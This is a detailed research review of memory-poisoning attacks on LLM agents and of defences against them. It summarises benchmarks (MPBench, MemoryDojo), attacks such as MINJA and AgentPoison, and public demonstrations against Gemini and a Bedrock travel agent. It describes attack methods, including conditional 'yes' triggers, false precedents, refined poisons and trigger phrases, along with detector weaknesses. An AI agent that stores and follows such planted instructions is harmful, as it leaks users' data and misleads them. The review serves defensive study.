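Dash and colleagues describe four channels through which agents write to long-term memory. The channels differ in what starts the write and in what determines the saved content.

| Channel | What starts the write | What determines the content | A harmless example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A request to save something | The request itself | The manager says, "Remember that we invoice in euros," and the agent saves that |
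| Standing policy | Any text the agent reads, if the system prompt tells it to save useful information | The model's judgement of what is useful | The agent reads that a customer has changed its order-number format and notes the new one |
| Summarising | A full context, or the end of a session | The summarising prompt and the model | After a long session on overdue bills, the agent saves a summary of who has paid |
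| Finished task | The agent's recognition that it has worked out something reusable | The model's judgement of which steps matter | The agent corrects an invoice with the wrong tax rate and saves the steps as a routine |

In the first channel, the agent stores whatever the instruction specifies, while in the other three the model infers what is worth keeping.

A customer's email can reach memory through any of these channels. The model may mistake a sentence in the email for a request from the manager. The saving policy may also be vague enough to cover the email. In the OpenClaw version that Dash and colleagues examined, the agent had instructions to save relevant or important information, which covers almost anything about billing. A long email can also fill the context, causing the software to summarise the session while the hostile text is still in it.

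The fourth channel is riskier in HERMES, an open-source agent from Nous Research that revises its saved routines as it uses them. HERMES treats every step that ran without an error as validated. If a routine includes a step that sends data to an attacker, each successful run makes that step look more established, and later steps may come to depend on its output.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the attack surface includes any text that can influence what the agent stores. A check that looks only for explicit requests to save something would therefore cover one of four channels.

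### Attacks with and without explicit markers

Dash and colleagues sort memory attacks into six classes. Three of them leave explicit markers in the text, which a classifier could in principle find:

- An explicit command tells the agent to remember something, or presents the attacker's wish as a user preference.
- A conditional command tells the agent to save something once the user gives a common reply, such as "yes". The agent then asks the user an innocent question and receives that reply.
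- Repetition puts the same claim into a document several times in different words, so that the model treats it as important when it summarises.

The other three have no such markers. A false fact states something untrue, for instance that a customer's accounts office has moved. A false precedent imitates the agent's own record of a successful task, with the attacker's step among the genuine ones. In the last class, the attacker leads the agent through a task that contains a hostile step, and the agent saves the whole task as a routine.

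### What MPBench measured

MPBench, the benchmark that Dash and colleagues built from these classes, contains 3,240 attack cases, with 240 for poisoned routines and 600 for each of the other five classes. The cases cover seven kinds of work, including email, calendars, web browsing and running code. The team tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, with their default settings and the same model, GPT-OSS-120B.

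Each case has two sessions. In the first, the agent does a task that involves a hostile document, email or tool result. When that session ends, another language model, acting as judge, compares the memory entries with the attacker's intended instruction, and a match counts as write success. In the second session, a user asks about a related subject, and the judge decides whether the agent's response carries out the attacker's aim. Only cases in which the write succeeded count towards this later-session effect.

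The share of all cases in which the whole attack works is therefore the product of the two rates:

P(write and later effect) = P(write) × P(later effect | write)

This gives 0.76 × 0.93, or about 70%, for conditional commands on HERMES, and 0.083 × 0.059, or about 0.5%, for false facts on OpenClaw. The table shows the same calculation for every class.

| Attack | OpenClaw: write | OpenClaw: later effect | OpenClaw: whole attack | HERMES: write | HERMES: later effect | HERMES: whole attack |
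|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
| Repetition | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
| False fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27.2% |
| False precedent | 31.67% | 11.72% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
| Poisoned routine | n/a | n/a | n/a | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36.0% |
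| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 5.3% | 66.67% | 64.70% | 42.7% |

OpenClaw has no channel for turning finished tasks into routines, so the last class doesn't apply to it.

An attack that reaches memory more often can be less likely to have an effect once stored. On OpenClaw, a conditional command reached memory nearly four times as often as an explicit one, but once stored it was much less likely to have an effect, so the two attacks were almost equally successful overall. A supplier who quotes only write success could therefore make the conditional command look far more dangerous than the explicit one.

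Dash and colleagues say that attacks with explicit markers did better on OpenClaw than those without, which is true of the group averages but not of every class. False precedents reached OpenClaw's memory more often than explicit commands did (31.67% against 18.25%). An agent that has learned to resist commands in documents may still store what looks like a record of completed work.

Which attacks succeed most often also depends on the test. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, false facts succeeded more often than planted actions or preferences, whereas in MPBench false facts had the lowest success rate on OpenClaw and the second lowest on HERMES. Xie and colleagues gave the agent an adversarial request directly, but an MPBench agent has to find the fact in outside material and decide that it is worth saving.

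### Why HERMES was easier to poison

Both agents ran on the same model, so the gap between them comes from the surrounding software and its prompts. Dash and colleagues attribute the difference in write success to HERMES's more permissive policy on what to save and to its 2,200-character threshold for condensing memory, which hostile text can easily reach. False facts enter memory only if the agent itself judges them worth saving, which happened in 64.50% of cases on HERMES but 8.33% on OpenClaw.

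The main difference for later effects is how the agents recall what they have saved. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* explains that HERMES keeps its own notes in one file and a profile of the user in another, and copies both into the system prompt when a session begins. A poisoned note is then present whatever the user asks, and models are trained to treat the system prompt as a source of standing instructions.

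An OpenClaw agent can see some stored notes without calling a search tool, although Dash and colleagues say it sees a memory only when it calls one. According to the *Memory* page of OpenClaw's documentation, the agent reads the daily notes for today and yesterday at the start of a session, and the file of lasting facts can also load automatically. A false preference from Monday's email could therefore be in the context on Tuesday without any search. The low rate of later effects on OpenClaw may not hold for notes in those files.

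MPBench can't show how much each design choice matters, because the two agents differ in several ways. A cleaner experiment would change only one agent's saving policy and rerun the same attacks.

### Four detectors on memory attacks

Dash and colleagues then ran four injection defences on the hostile texts, and on harmless texts to measure false alarms. MPBench includes 2,997 harmless texts, some of which contain information the agent should save. The defences were the detector PIGuard, the sanitisers DataFilter and CommandSans, and PromptArmor, which prompts a general language model (here one with 70 billion parameters) to look for injections. The team also retrained or adapted three of the four for memory attacks.

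| Defence | Caught, with explicit markers | Caught, without markers | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48.33% | 46.66% | 5.33% |
| DataFilter | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| CommandSans | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 72.78% | 43.33% | 8.67% |
| PromptArmor | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 74.45% | 42.34% | 2.67% |

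PromptArmor was clearly the best of the defences tested, catching 67.67% of all attacks. But the figure depends on the mix of attacks tested, and an attacker who knows about the detector would avoid explicit markers. DataFilter flagged harmless texts more than twice as often as hostile ones.

Frequent false alarms can make an agent much less useful. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) cites an AgentDojo result in which a detector's false alarms reduced the share of harmless tasks GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

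If PromptArmor caught each class of attack on a HERMES agent at the average rate for its group, and the attacks it missed were as likely to work as the rest, the success rate of conditional commands would fall from about 70% to 11%. The rate would fall only from 36% to 21% for poisoned routines and from 27% to 16% for false facts. By this rough calculation, the detector would more than halve the overall risk, but attacks without markers would then succeed more often than those with markers.

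Retraining PIGuard raised its detection of attacks without markers from 18.34% to 46.66%, although it also caused more false alarms. Dash and colleagues, who report this result, suggest that the weakness is structural because adapting PromptArmor didn't help, but the PIGuard result is evidence against that. Better training can evidently help a detector catch more of these attacks, but no amount of it would let the detector judge from the email alone whether a customer has really moved.

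### What the detector results prove

The results show that a company can't rely on an input detector alone to protect an agent's memory. They are much weaker evidence about injection defences in general, because all four tested systems inspect or edit incoming text. Dash and colleagues didn't test any design like CaMeL, which keeps outside text from choosing the agent's actions and so could stop an email from triggering a save at all.

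They conclude that memory poisoning is "fundamentally different from prompt injection", but their own attack classes only partly support this. An explicit command to save something is an ordinary prompt injection that targets the memory tool, and a conditional command is the same attack with a delay. Both would fail if the model reliably ignored commands in outside text, which supports the view that the two threats share one underlying failure. Repetition is harder to classify because it can influence the summariser without giving a command. False facts, false precedents and poisoned routines would remain a problem even for a model that never followed commands in outside text, because the agent saves them as part of its normal work.

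A detector can also miss an instruction that is plainly there. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026), the attackers wrote two versions of each hostile message. One gave orders, while the other stated false facts or made polite requests. In one polite request, an email from an outside vendor introduces a new colleague in charge of records and asks the agent's user to include her in correspondence, as ordinary office emails often do. GPT-5.4-mini, working as a detector in the style of PromptArmor, caught 85% of the versions that gave orders but only 6% of the others. DataFilter caught neither.

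A detector's position also matters. Leong tested six defences on nine open models that had to search a document collection containing a fake compliance memo. Two defences filtered only the user's request, so they never examined the memo, which arrived through the search. Two others examined the retrieved documents but let the memo through. One used a classifier built from 60 examples, and the other used a very small language model as judge. Three leading models flagged the same memo when Leong asked them to judge it, so a stronger detector in the right place could have helped. None of the six defences checked what the agent saved. The agent wrote to memory in all 2,520 attack runs, though Leong had selected models known to store the memo, and the user's request told the agent to save any compliance rules it found.

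The choice of model can also protect memory. In Leong's tests of 29 hosted models, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly didn't store the forwarding rule. In one set of runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 saved a security alert about the memo instead. MPBench used a single model, so its rates could be much lower or higher for an agent that runs on a different one.

Two features of MPBench could also have affected the rates, in opposite directions. For email, Slack and web browsing, the team put the hostile text directly into the context, so the agent always encountered it. But they also labelled the text as external data and told the agent not to trust it, which a deployed agent's software may not do.

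### Checking each entry before the agent saves it

Agents typically lack a check between deciding to save something and saving it. Dash and colleagues recommend adding one, but they don't test the controls they propose. Other groups have measured some controls of this kind.

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared defences on 1,227 cases and ten models. Some attacks planted a single harmful entry. Others split the poison among several entries that looked harmless separately. Against the invoice agent, an attacker might mention a customer's second accounts office in one email, say in another that this office now handles payments, and give its address in a third. A third type of attack planted entries that matter only in a certain situation, such as a rule for the month-end report.

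The table gives the share of cases in which the agent later behaved as the attacker wanted, whether or not the write had succeeded. The second column shows how often the agent answered correctly when nobody attacked.

| Defence | Right answers without an attack | All attacks | Single entry | Split entries | Dormant entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.40% | 62.55% | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% |
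| PromptGuard, an injection detector | 93.27% | 27.65% | 12.57% | 30.38% | 35.11% |
| Consistency check before writing | 93.71% | 20.09% | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% |
| Language model judging each write | 93.81% | 17.84% | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% |
| Combination of three defences | 93.77% | 10.70% | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% |

An ordinary injection detector more than halved the success rate of these attacks, so such detectors do help protect memory. Checks designed for memory writes worked better, and they lowered the share of correct answers by less than one percentage point. Combining a write check with a filter for unusual entries and a control at recall worked best.

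Gao and colleagues argue that checks on memory writes have a structural weakness against split and dormant entries. The argument is convincing for split entries, because a note that a customer has two offices looks harmless when checked on its own. It is weaker for dormant entries. Their example is a rule to send a blind copy of every month-end financial report to an outside address, and the whole rule is visible when the agent saves it. The language-model judge reduced the success rate of dormant entries from 76.72% to 19.23%, slightly below the rate for split entries under the same judge.

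Some filters do more harm than good. One that rejected high-perplexity text left the overall attack success rate at 58.64% and reduced accuracy without an attack to 61.28%.

### How strict should the saving policy be?

A narrow write policy states what the agent may store and leaves less to the model's judgement. Torres and colleagues tested three levels of strictness in a system they call AM-Sentry. They used five memory designs, four models and 16 attack scenarios delivered by email or calendar invitation. Without a defence, the poisoned content reached memory in about 98% of attempts.

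The loosest policy has a language model judge whether the information is likely to be useful. It admitted about 97% of the polite attacks with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge and about 80% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A false billing address looks useful, so testing for usefulness alone offers little protection.

The middle policy asks the judge for four scores between 0 and 1, and then applies fixed rules:

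U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t(1 − o)

Here u measures how useful the entry would be, and r measures how reliable the information seems. The score t is higher for types of entry that can direct the agent's behaviour: 1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for a plain fact. The score o is higher for sources that the company knows: 1 for the user, 0.5 for a client and 0.2 for an untrusted sender. The system saves the entry only if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6.

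If an untrusted sender tells the invoice agent to forward invoices, V is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the system rejects the entry. But if the judge classes the same request as a workflow, V falls to 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the entry passes this test. An instruction from a client also passes, with a V of 0.5. For a false billing address from an untrusted sender, V is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The address can still fail on U, but a judge that rates it as essential would give it a U of at least 0.6, however unreliable the address seems.

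The results are consistent with these gaps, as the middle policy still admitted about 70% or more of the polite attacks with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges.

The strictest policy has a model give each entry seven scores and rejects any entry that is too likely to change the agent's behaviour, whatever its other scores. A second model then reviews the result for signs that the text has misled the first. This policy admitted an average of 15% of the polite attacks with the three larger models, but 77% with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A company that uses a small model to judge every write may therefore get little protection from even a strict policy.

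To measure how the defences affected ordinary use, Torres and colleagues gave the agents a simulated week of 32 emails and calendar events, then tested what they remembered and whether they chose the right tools. Some events changed earlier ones, such as by moving a client demonstration to a new date. These changes are a good test because a genuine update contradicts the store just as a false one does. For one memory design, A-Mem, the similarity between the agent's answers and the correct ones generally fell by 0.01 to 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1, under the strictest policy or with an added screen at recall. Its tool-call accuracy changed little. ExpeL, which stores records of past tasks, lost more performance as the policy became stricter.

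The 15% figure comes from attackers who didn't know about the defence. Torres and colleagues chose the weights in their formulas by intuition, and an attacker who knew those weights could word a request to look like a workflow or a contact update.

### What the checks cost on an ordinary day

Almost everything an agent reads is harmless, so a defence's small side effects on each message can outweigh the benefit of stopping a rare attack. Bhowmik measured these side effects in five long conversations without any attacks, running each test three times. The agent processed 750 turns per run and then answered 255 questions from memory.

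A filter for known injection phrases blocked nothing and used no extra tokens. A language model that screened each turn blocked 9 of 2,250 turns, the same three in every run, and added 1.5% to the agent's token use. Neither caused a detectable loss of accuracy, though the experiment was too small to rule out a loss of a few percentage points.

These figures are encouraging, but the conversations were easier to screen than business mail. A company's inbox is full of new addresses, changed payment terms and instructions about documents, all of which resemble attacks. Bhowmik also included a provenance check meant to block any turn that didn't come from the user. The conversations didn't record where each turn came from, so the software treated every turn as the user's own and the check could never block anything. For the invoice agent, the same rule would reject everything learned from a customer's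 email, including the new order-number format.

### Separating sources before the agent summarises

A less drastic rule would let outside text supply facts but not preferences or procedures. The manager could tell the agent to forward invoices to an auditor, but if the same instruction came in an email, the agent would at most store a note that the sender had asked for it. Dash and colleagues recommend keeping outside content separate from the user's input when the agent decides what to write to memory, and recording the origin of every entry.

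The software has to maintain this separation when it summarises text. Once a model has condensed the manager's request and a customer's email into one paragraph, a filter that reads only that paragraph can't reliably identify the source of each part. The software could instead summarise trusted and untrusted text separately, or keep outside text out of the summary altogether. It should also count repeated claims from one sender as a single claim, which would weaken the repetition attacks that were so effective on HERMES. Dash and colleagues propose filtering summaries by source but give no figures for how well this works or how much useful information an agent would lose.

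The strongest reported result for fixing an entry's origin comes from Louck, who tested it on eight leading models. Attacks that disguised their origin succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing defences but never against Louck's system, which also completed all the legitimate work in the test. The result depends on correct source labels.

### Asking the user

The software can also request a person's approval before it saves an entry. Nous Research's guide to HERMES's files, *Which File Does What?*, lists a "write_approval" setting among the agent's memory features.

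Confirmation can fail against conditional commands, the attack class with the highest write success on OpenClaw. The user says "yes" to a different question, and the agent takes the reply as permission to save the attacker's text. A useful confirmation therefore has to come from the software, not from the model's conversation with the user. It should show the exact entry and its source. A manager would probably refuse "Save this preference from a customer's email: send a copy of every invoice to this outside address?" but might well accept "Save the updated billing preferences?"

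Even a clear question about a customer's new address doesn't help much if the manager can't tell whether the address is right, so someone has to check it, perhaps by calling the number already on file. None of these experiments measured how often users approve poisoned entries or how much time the approval prompts take. If the agent asked about every note, people would soon approve them without reading, so the company could limit the questions to entries from outside that affect recipients, payments or permissions.

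## How much harm does a stored poison do later?

A poisoned note that passes every check on memory writes has no effect until the agent recalls it and acts on it. In MemoryDojo, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the attacker's aim recurred in none to nearly half of later tasks, depending on the memory system, the wording of the hostile text and what the agent already remembered.

### What can happen to a saved note

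Suppose the invoice agent has saved a false preference for copying outgoing invoices to an outside address. When the memory system condenses the note, it may drop the address, which makes the note useless to the attacker. Even if the note stays intact, a search may never retrieve it, or the model may not follow it. If the model does follow it, the record of that session will include an invoice copied to the address, and the memory system may save this as a new note about how the company sends invoices.

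Yang and colleagues measured each of these steps and summarised the outcome in two rates. Both leave out the session in which the agent read the hostile text:

per-task rate = later tasks that carry out the aim ÷ all later tasks

per-sequence rate = task sequences with at least one such task ÷ all sequences

The per-task rate is also a product of two probabilities:

P(aim carried out) = P(poison recalled) × P(aim carried out | poison recalled)

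MPBench tests one later session for each attack, so it can't show whether a poison fades or spreads over time.

### One poisoned tool result in 155 task sequences

Yang and colleagues built 155 sequences of between 3 and 60 tasks. In 93 of them, the agent did one kind of work: office tasks, travel, banking or Slack messages. Another 31 mixed all four kinds, and the last 31 repeated the mixed sequences with an agent that already had a long history of ordinary conversations. Each task was a separate session, and only the agent's memory and the state of the simulated applications carried over.

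The one poisoned tool result normally came in the first session. It was meant to make the agent take an action that depended on the kind of work, such as emailing a particular address, recommending a certain hotel or transferring $10 to a given account. The team ran five open-source memory systems with the same model, GPT-5.6-Luna.

The table shows the results for the 93 single-domain sequences. "Original session" is the share of runs in which the agent carried out the aim in the session where it read the text.

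| Memory system | What it stores | Plain text: original session | Plain text: later tasks | Refined text: original session | Refined text: later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes on each session | 25.3% | 21.0% | 19.4% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | A graph of people, things and relations | 23.1% | 7.8% | 4.3% | 9.3% |
| Letta | Core notes that always load, and a searchable archive | 24.2% | 15.3% | 25.8% | 46.3% |
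| Mem0 | Short extracted facts | 21.0% | 7.9% | 9.7% | 21.0% |
| Memora | Facts linked to records of whole sessions | 23.1% | 20.4% | 24.7% | 29.8% |

With plain text, four of the systems stored some version of the poison in at least about 98% of runs. Mem0 did so in 61%, probably because extracting short facts discards much of a session. The systems also differed in recall, with A-MEM retrieving the poison in 90% of later tasks and Graphiti in 33%. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the hostile text word for word, but the text never reached the model because Graphiti's search returns relations between things instead of the original passages.

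A second model produced the refined text by rewriting the attacker's message over several rounds, using a description of the memory system and feedback from trial runs on separate, synthetic tasks. For A-MEM and Letta, the agent recalled the refined poison only slightly more often, and the gain came mostly from a higher chance that the agent would act on the poison once it was recalled. With Letta, that chance rose from 24% to 64%.

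With refined text, the poison took effect at a higher rate in later tasks than in the original session in all five systems. The refinement process selected texts for their effect on later tasks, which makes this result more likely, but a real attacker could select texts the same way. A test that stopped after the original session would have put Graphiti's risk at 4.3%, although the poison took effect at least once in 30% of Graphiti's sequences.

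Even with plain text, single-session tests can understate the risk. In every system, the agent was less likely to carry out the attacker's aim in an average later task than in the original session. But a sequence contains many later tasks, and in A-MEM, Graphiti and Memora, the share of sequences affected at least once was higher than the attack's success rate in the original session.

The later harm depends on the model as well as the memory system. When Yang and colleagues reused the refined texts on GPT-5.4-mini, an agent with Graphiti recalled the poison in 38% of later tasks but carried out its aim in only 0.3%. Across all four models in the study, Graphiti had the lowest later-task rate, while A-MEM and Memora had consistently high rates.

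### How 5% of tasks can affect 45% of sequences

A deployed agent will usually have many genuine notes before an attacker reaches it. To imitate this, Yang and colleagues loaded each memory system with an average of 48 ordinary conversations before starting a mixed sequence. The fair baseline is the same mixed sequences without those conversations, because mixing different kinds of work lowers the rates by itself.

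| Memory system | Poison recalled, without → with history | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% → 38.0% | 8.2% → 4.7% | 46.8% → 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% → 5.3% | 2.7% → 1.5% | 25.0% → 12.9% |
| Letta | 55.7% → 7.9% | 14.3% → 0% | 37.9% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% → 19.4% | 6.4% → 2.6% | 32.3% → 21.8% |
| Memora | 74.4% → 44.2% | 8.4% → 5.3% | 60.5% → 45.2% |

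Memora's last two figures are compatible because one is a share of tasks and the other a share of runs. The team ran each of the 31 sequences with four attack aims, making 124 runs with 2,596 later tasks in total. About 138 of those tasks (5.3%) went wrong, spread across 56 runs (45.2%), so each affected run had on average two or three bad tasks among many good ones.

If the 138 tasks had been scattered at random, about 59% of the runs would have contained at least one. The measured share is lower, so the bad tasks were somewhat clustered in certain runs. The per-sequence rate is closer to the chance that a stored poison ever causes a leak, and the per-task rate indicates how many invoices leak. At 40 tasks a day, a 5.3% rate would mean about two bad tasks a day for as long as it lasted.

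The company might not notice the poisoning from the agent's ordinary work, because poisoning barely reduced the share of genuine tasks the agent completed in these runs. But it did make agents with A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0 worse at answering questions about their earlier genuine conversations.

The ordinary conversations all came before the attack, so they show how a poison competes with existing notes, but not how well it works after 50 more harmless sessions. The mixed sequences without a history give some evidence of how the effect changes over time. In four systems, the later-task rate was lower in sessions more than 30 tasks after the attack than in the first ten sessions after it. Letta's rate stayed at around 15%, probably because its core notes load in every session.

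Letta was also the only system in which a history stopped the attack completely. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing notes influence what Letta promotes to its core memory. A poison can last once it is in the core, but it may not get there if the core is already full of genuine material. A new agent with an empty memory may therefore be most vulnerable in its first weeks.

### Do ordinary memories protect an agent?

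An earlier attack, MINJA, had much higher success rates. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker is an ordinary user who can only send requests and read the answers. The agent keeps one memory for all its users and looks up similar past requests as examples to follow.

The attacker asks normal-looking questions, for example about one patient, and adds a claim that the patient's data is now filed under someone else's number. The agent accepts the claim, reasons from it and stores the exchange. Over several requests, the attacker removes more of the claim each time, until memory holds ordinary questions paired with the wrong reasoning. When a doctor later asks about the patient, the agent finds those records and copies their reasoning.

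Across agents for health records, online shopping and exam questions, 98.2% of the attacker's requests produced the intended false record. On average, 76.8% of later requests about the chosen subject then went wrong. This rate isn't directly comparable with the per-task rates from MemoryDojo, because Dong and colleagues tested only requests that mentioned the chosen patient, product or term. If one request in 20 mentioned the chosen patient and 76.8% of those went wrong, fewer than 4% of all requests would go wrong for this reason.

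*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on a health-records agent and found that a few genuine memories could nearly stop it. The attack succeeded in 62% of attempts with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B when the agent's memory started empty. Those rates fell to 6.7% and 0% when it started with six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient.

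The protection weakened when the agent recalled more records for each request. At ten records instead of three, the attack succeeded in 38% of attempts with GPT-4o-mini and 27% with Llama. A longer list leaves room for poisoned records even if genuine ones rank higher.

Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be very hard to poison this way. They tested only one pair of patients and one question, which is too little evidence for that conclusion. Their agent also ranked records by how few single-character changes would turn one text into another, which favours genuine questions that mention only the right patient.

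Dong and colleagues had already tested the effect of raising the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100. Attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of health records, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on a second set, where the attacker aimed to swap medicines. It barely changed for the shopping agent. These ordinary requests didn't concern the attacker's chosen subject, whereas two of the six records in Sunil and colleagues' test did.

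Genuine memories seem to limit the harm most when they concern the same subject as the poisoned memory and rank above it in a search. An agent with ten past invoices for a customer may keep using the right address even if a false one is stored in its memory. If the customer signed up yesterday, the agent has no past invoices to counter the false address.

The oldest of these attacks, *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), assumes the most access. The attacker can add records directly to the store, for example by editing Wikipedia pages that feed a knowledge base. The attacker also knows the software that turns texts into embeddings, although the attack often worked on other embedding software too. The attacker uses that knowledge to construct a trigger phrase whose embedding lies far from those of ordinary requests. The search then returns the poisoned records whenever a request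 contains the phrase, and hardly ever otherwise.

Ordinary memories would offer less protection against this attack, because the trigger phrase moves the request away from them. But the phrase has to appear in the victim's request, and Dong and colleagues object that an attacker usually can't put it there. Chen and colleagues report that the search found the poison in 82% of cases and the whole attack worked in 63%, with poison making up less than 0.1% of the store.

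| Study | What the attacker can do | What else the attack needs | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Add text to one tool result, once | An agent that saves the text; for refined text, knowledge of the memory system | 7.8–21.0% of later tasks with plain text, 9.3–46.3% with refined text |
| Dong and colleagues | Send requests as an ordinary user | A memory that all users share | 76.8% of later requests about the chosen subject |
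| Sunil and colleagues | Send requests as an ordinary user | A memory that all users share | 53–62% with an empty memory, 0–6.7% with six genuine records |
| Chen and colleagues | Add records to the store | Knowledge of an embedding model; a trigger in the victim's request | 63% of requests with the trigger |

The attacker in MemoryDojo most resembles an outsider who emails the invoicing company. MINJA would matter if customers could talk to the agent directly and it stored their conversations in the same memory as the manager's.

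### Attempts and demonstrations outside the laboratory

The prompts that Microsoft found behind "Summarize with AI" buttons in February 2026 came from legitimate businesses. They covered finance, health, legal services and more than ten other industries, and one came from a security company. The most aggressive prompts tried to store a paragraph of marketing copy. Website owners can add these buttons without any skill by using ready-made software.

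These findings are good evidence that companies are trying to poison assistants' memories, but they don't show that anyone made a worse decision as a result. Microsoft's example of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier after clicking such a button is hypothetical, and so are its examples about investments and children's games.

Establishing harm would take several more steps. A company's click logs can show which employees opened such a link, and Microsoft has published searches for finding them. The assistant's saved memories can show whether it stored the instruction. Someone would then have to find a later recommendation that the memory changed and a decision based on that recommendation.

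*Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes a conditional command used against Google's Gemini assistant. Testing on his own account, the researcher asked Gemini to summarise a document, answered "yes" to an innocent question at the end of the summary, and found that Gemini had saved his age as 102. Google rated the problem as low in both likelihood and impact, and Gemini displays a notice when it saves a memory. The OECD's AI incident monitor lists the demonstration under the title *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025) and refers to potential harm.

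In October 2025, Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 demonstrated a complete data leak on a travel assistant it had built with Amazon Bedrock Agents. The user gave the assistant a link to a hostile web page. Nothing looked wrong during that session, because the page's hidden text targeted the model that summarizes the session afterwards. Days later, the user booked another trip. The assistant loaded the poisoned summary as part of its system instructions, made the booking correctly and quietly sent the details to the attacker's server.

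Unit 42 ran the attack without Bedrock's optional guardrails and says it doesn't reveal a vulnerability in the platform. Amazon says that turning on the guardrail against prompt attacks is an effective defence. The demonstration therefore shows what can happen to an agent without guardrails, but doesn't measure how often the attack would succeed with them on.

Cisco exploited MemoryTrap, the weakness in Claude Code, by planting advice on handling passwords and keys. The poisoned agent then recommended putting a secret key directly into shared source code and gave no warning. This too was a research demonstration, and none of the three disclosures reports a real victim.

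### Controls when the agent recalls a note

After a poisoned entry is in memory, software can still withhold it from the model or limit what it may affect. Source labels can be used for both. They stopped every disguised attack in Louck's tests, which assumed the labels were correct.

Microsoft's links put hostile text in the box where the user types, so a system that records who made each request would wrongly label the resulting memory as the user's own. To label it correctly, the software would need to distinguish text the user typed from text a link filled in.

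*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), on attacks that spread between agents, proposes a stricter design. Text from outside goes into a separate store of candidate memories, and the software, not the model, controls which entries are promoted to trusted memory. Trusted entries that load automatically have a fixed structure and little authority. The invoice agent could keep a customer's order-number format in a dedicated field, but couldn't turn an email into a general rule about how to send invoices. According to the paper, the tradeoff is that free-form memory becomes less expressive.

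Another way to screen recalled notes is to compare them with one another. A-MemGuard looks for a memory that leads to different reasoning from the rest, but Torres and colleagues point out that this doesn't suit a memory made of facts, which have no comparable lines of reasoning. If a customer has only one recorded address, for example, there is no other to compare it with. Dong and colleagues found that embeddings didn't help either, because poisoned and genuine records were too similar for a filter to separate.

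Sunil and colleagues tested trust scores combined with expiry. Their system gave each candidate entry a score between 0 and 1, lowered the score as the entry aged, and ignored entries below a threshold when the agent searched its memory. The initial score depended on several checks. One compared the agent's answer with the known correct answer, which a deployed agent wouldn't have.

The results depended almost entirely on which model scored the candidates. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, including the genuine ones, so memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, each with a perfect score of 1.0, and 54 of those were poisoned. A filter that removed entries scoring below 0.5 at recall would have caught none of them. Sunil and colleagues conclude that the scores measured the model's confidence rather than the entry's safety.

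Neither run tested whether expiry works over time. Its limits are easy to see with a simple rule in which trust halves every h days:

trust after a days = t × 2^(−a/h)

With h = 30, an entry that starts at t = 1 stays above 0.5 for 30 days. The false invoice preference from 3 March would therefore still be active on 24 March. The manager's genuine preferences would expire on the same schedule unless someone renewed them. Dong and colleagues add that an attacker can plant an entry shortly before the victim uses the agent. A copy of the poison in a new note would also start at full trust unless the software gave it the original's age.

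Separating memory by user has a clearer effect on some attacks. MINJA depends on a shared memory, so giving each user a separate store removes its normal route. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could hijack the victim's account, but that is harder. Separation doesn't help when the victim's own session brings in the poison. Unit 42's travel assistant kept a separate memory for each user, and the attack still worked on the person who opened the link.

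At the invoicing company, the attacker isn't a user, so giving each employee a separate memory would only limit the damage to the employee whose session read the email. Separating notes by customer would suit the company better, because a false preference from one customer's email could then affect only that customer's invoices.

MemoryDojo offers some indirect evidence for dividing memory by kind of work. In the mixed sequences, the poison took effect in 11% to 38% of later tasks of the kind the attacker had targeted, but in at most 6.4% of other tasks. Keeping a separate memory for each kind of work should prevent most of the effects on other tasks, but it wouldn't protect later tasks of the targeted kind, where the risk is larger.

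### Why deleting the original entry may not be enough

Microsoft and Embrace The Red advise users to look through their saved memories and delete anything suspicious. This works if the poison is in one entry that a person would recognise, but Yang and colleagues found that it often isn't.

They recorded whether each poison the agent recalled was in an entry from the original session, in one the memory system created or changed later, or in both. With refined text, 37% to 63% of the tasks where the agent recalled poison involved at least one later entry, depending on the system. With plain text, the range was 18% to 40%. In every task that involved a later entry, deleting only the original entries would still have let some poison reach the model.

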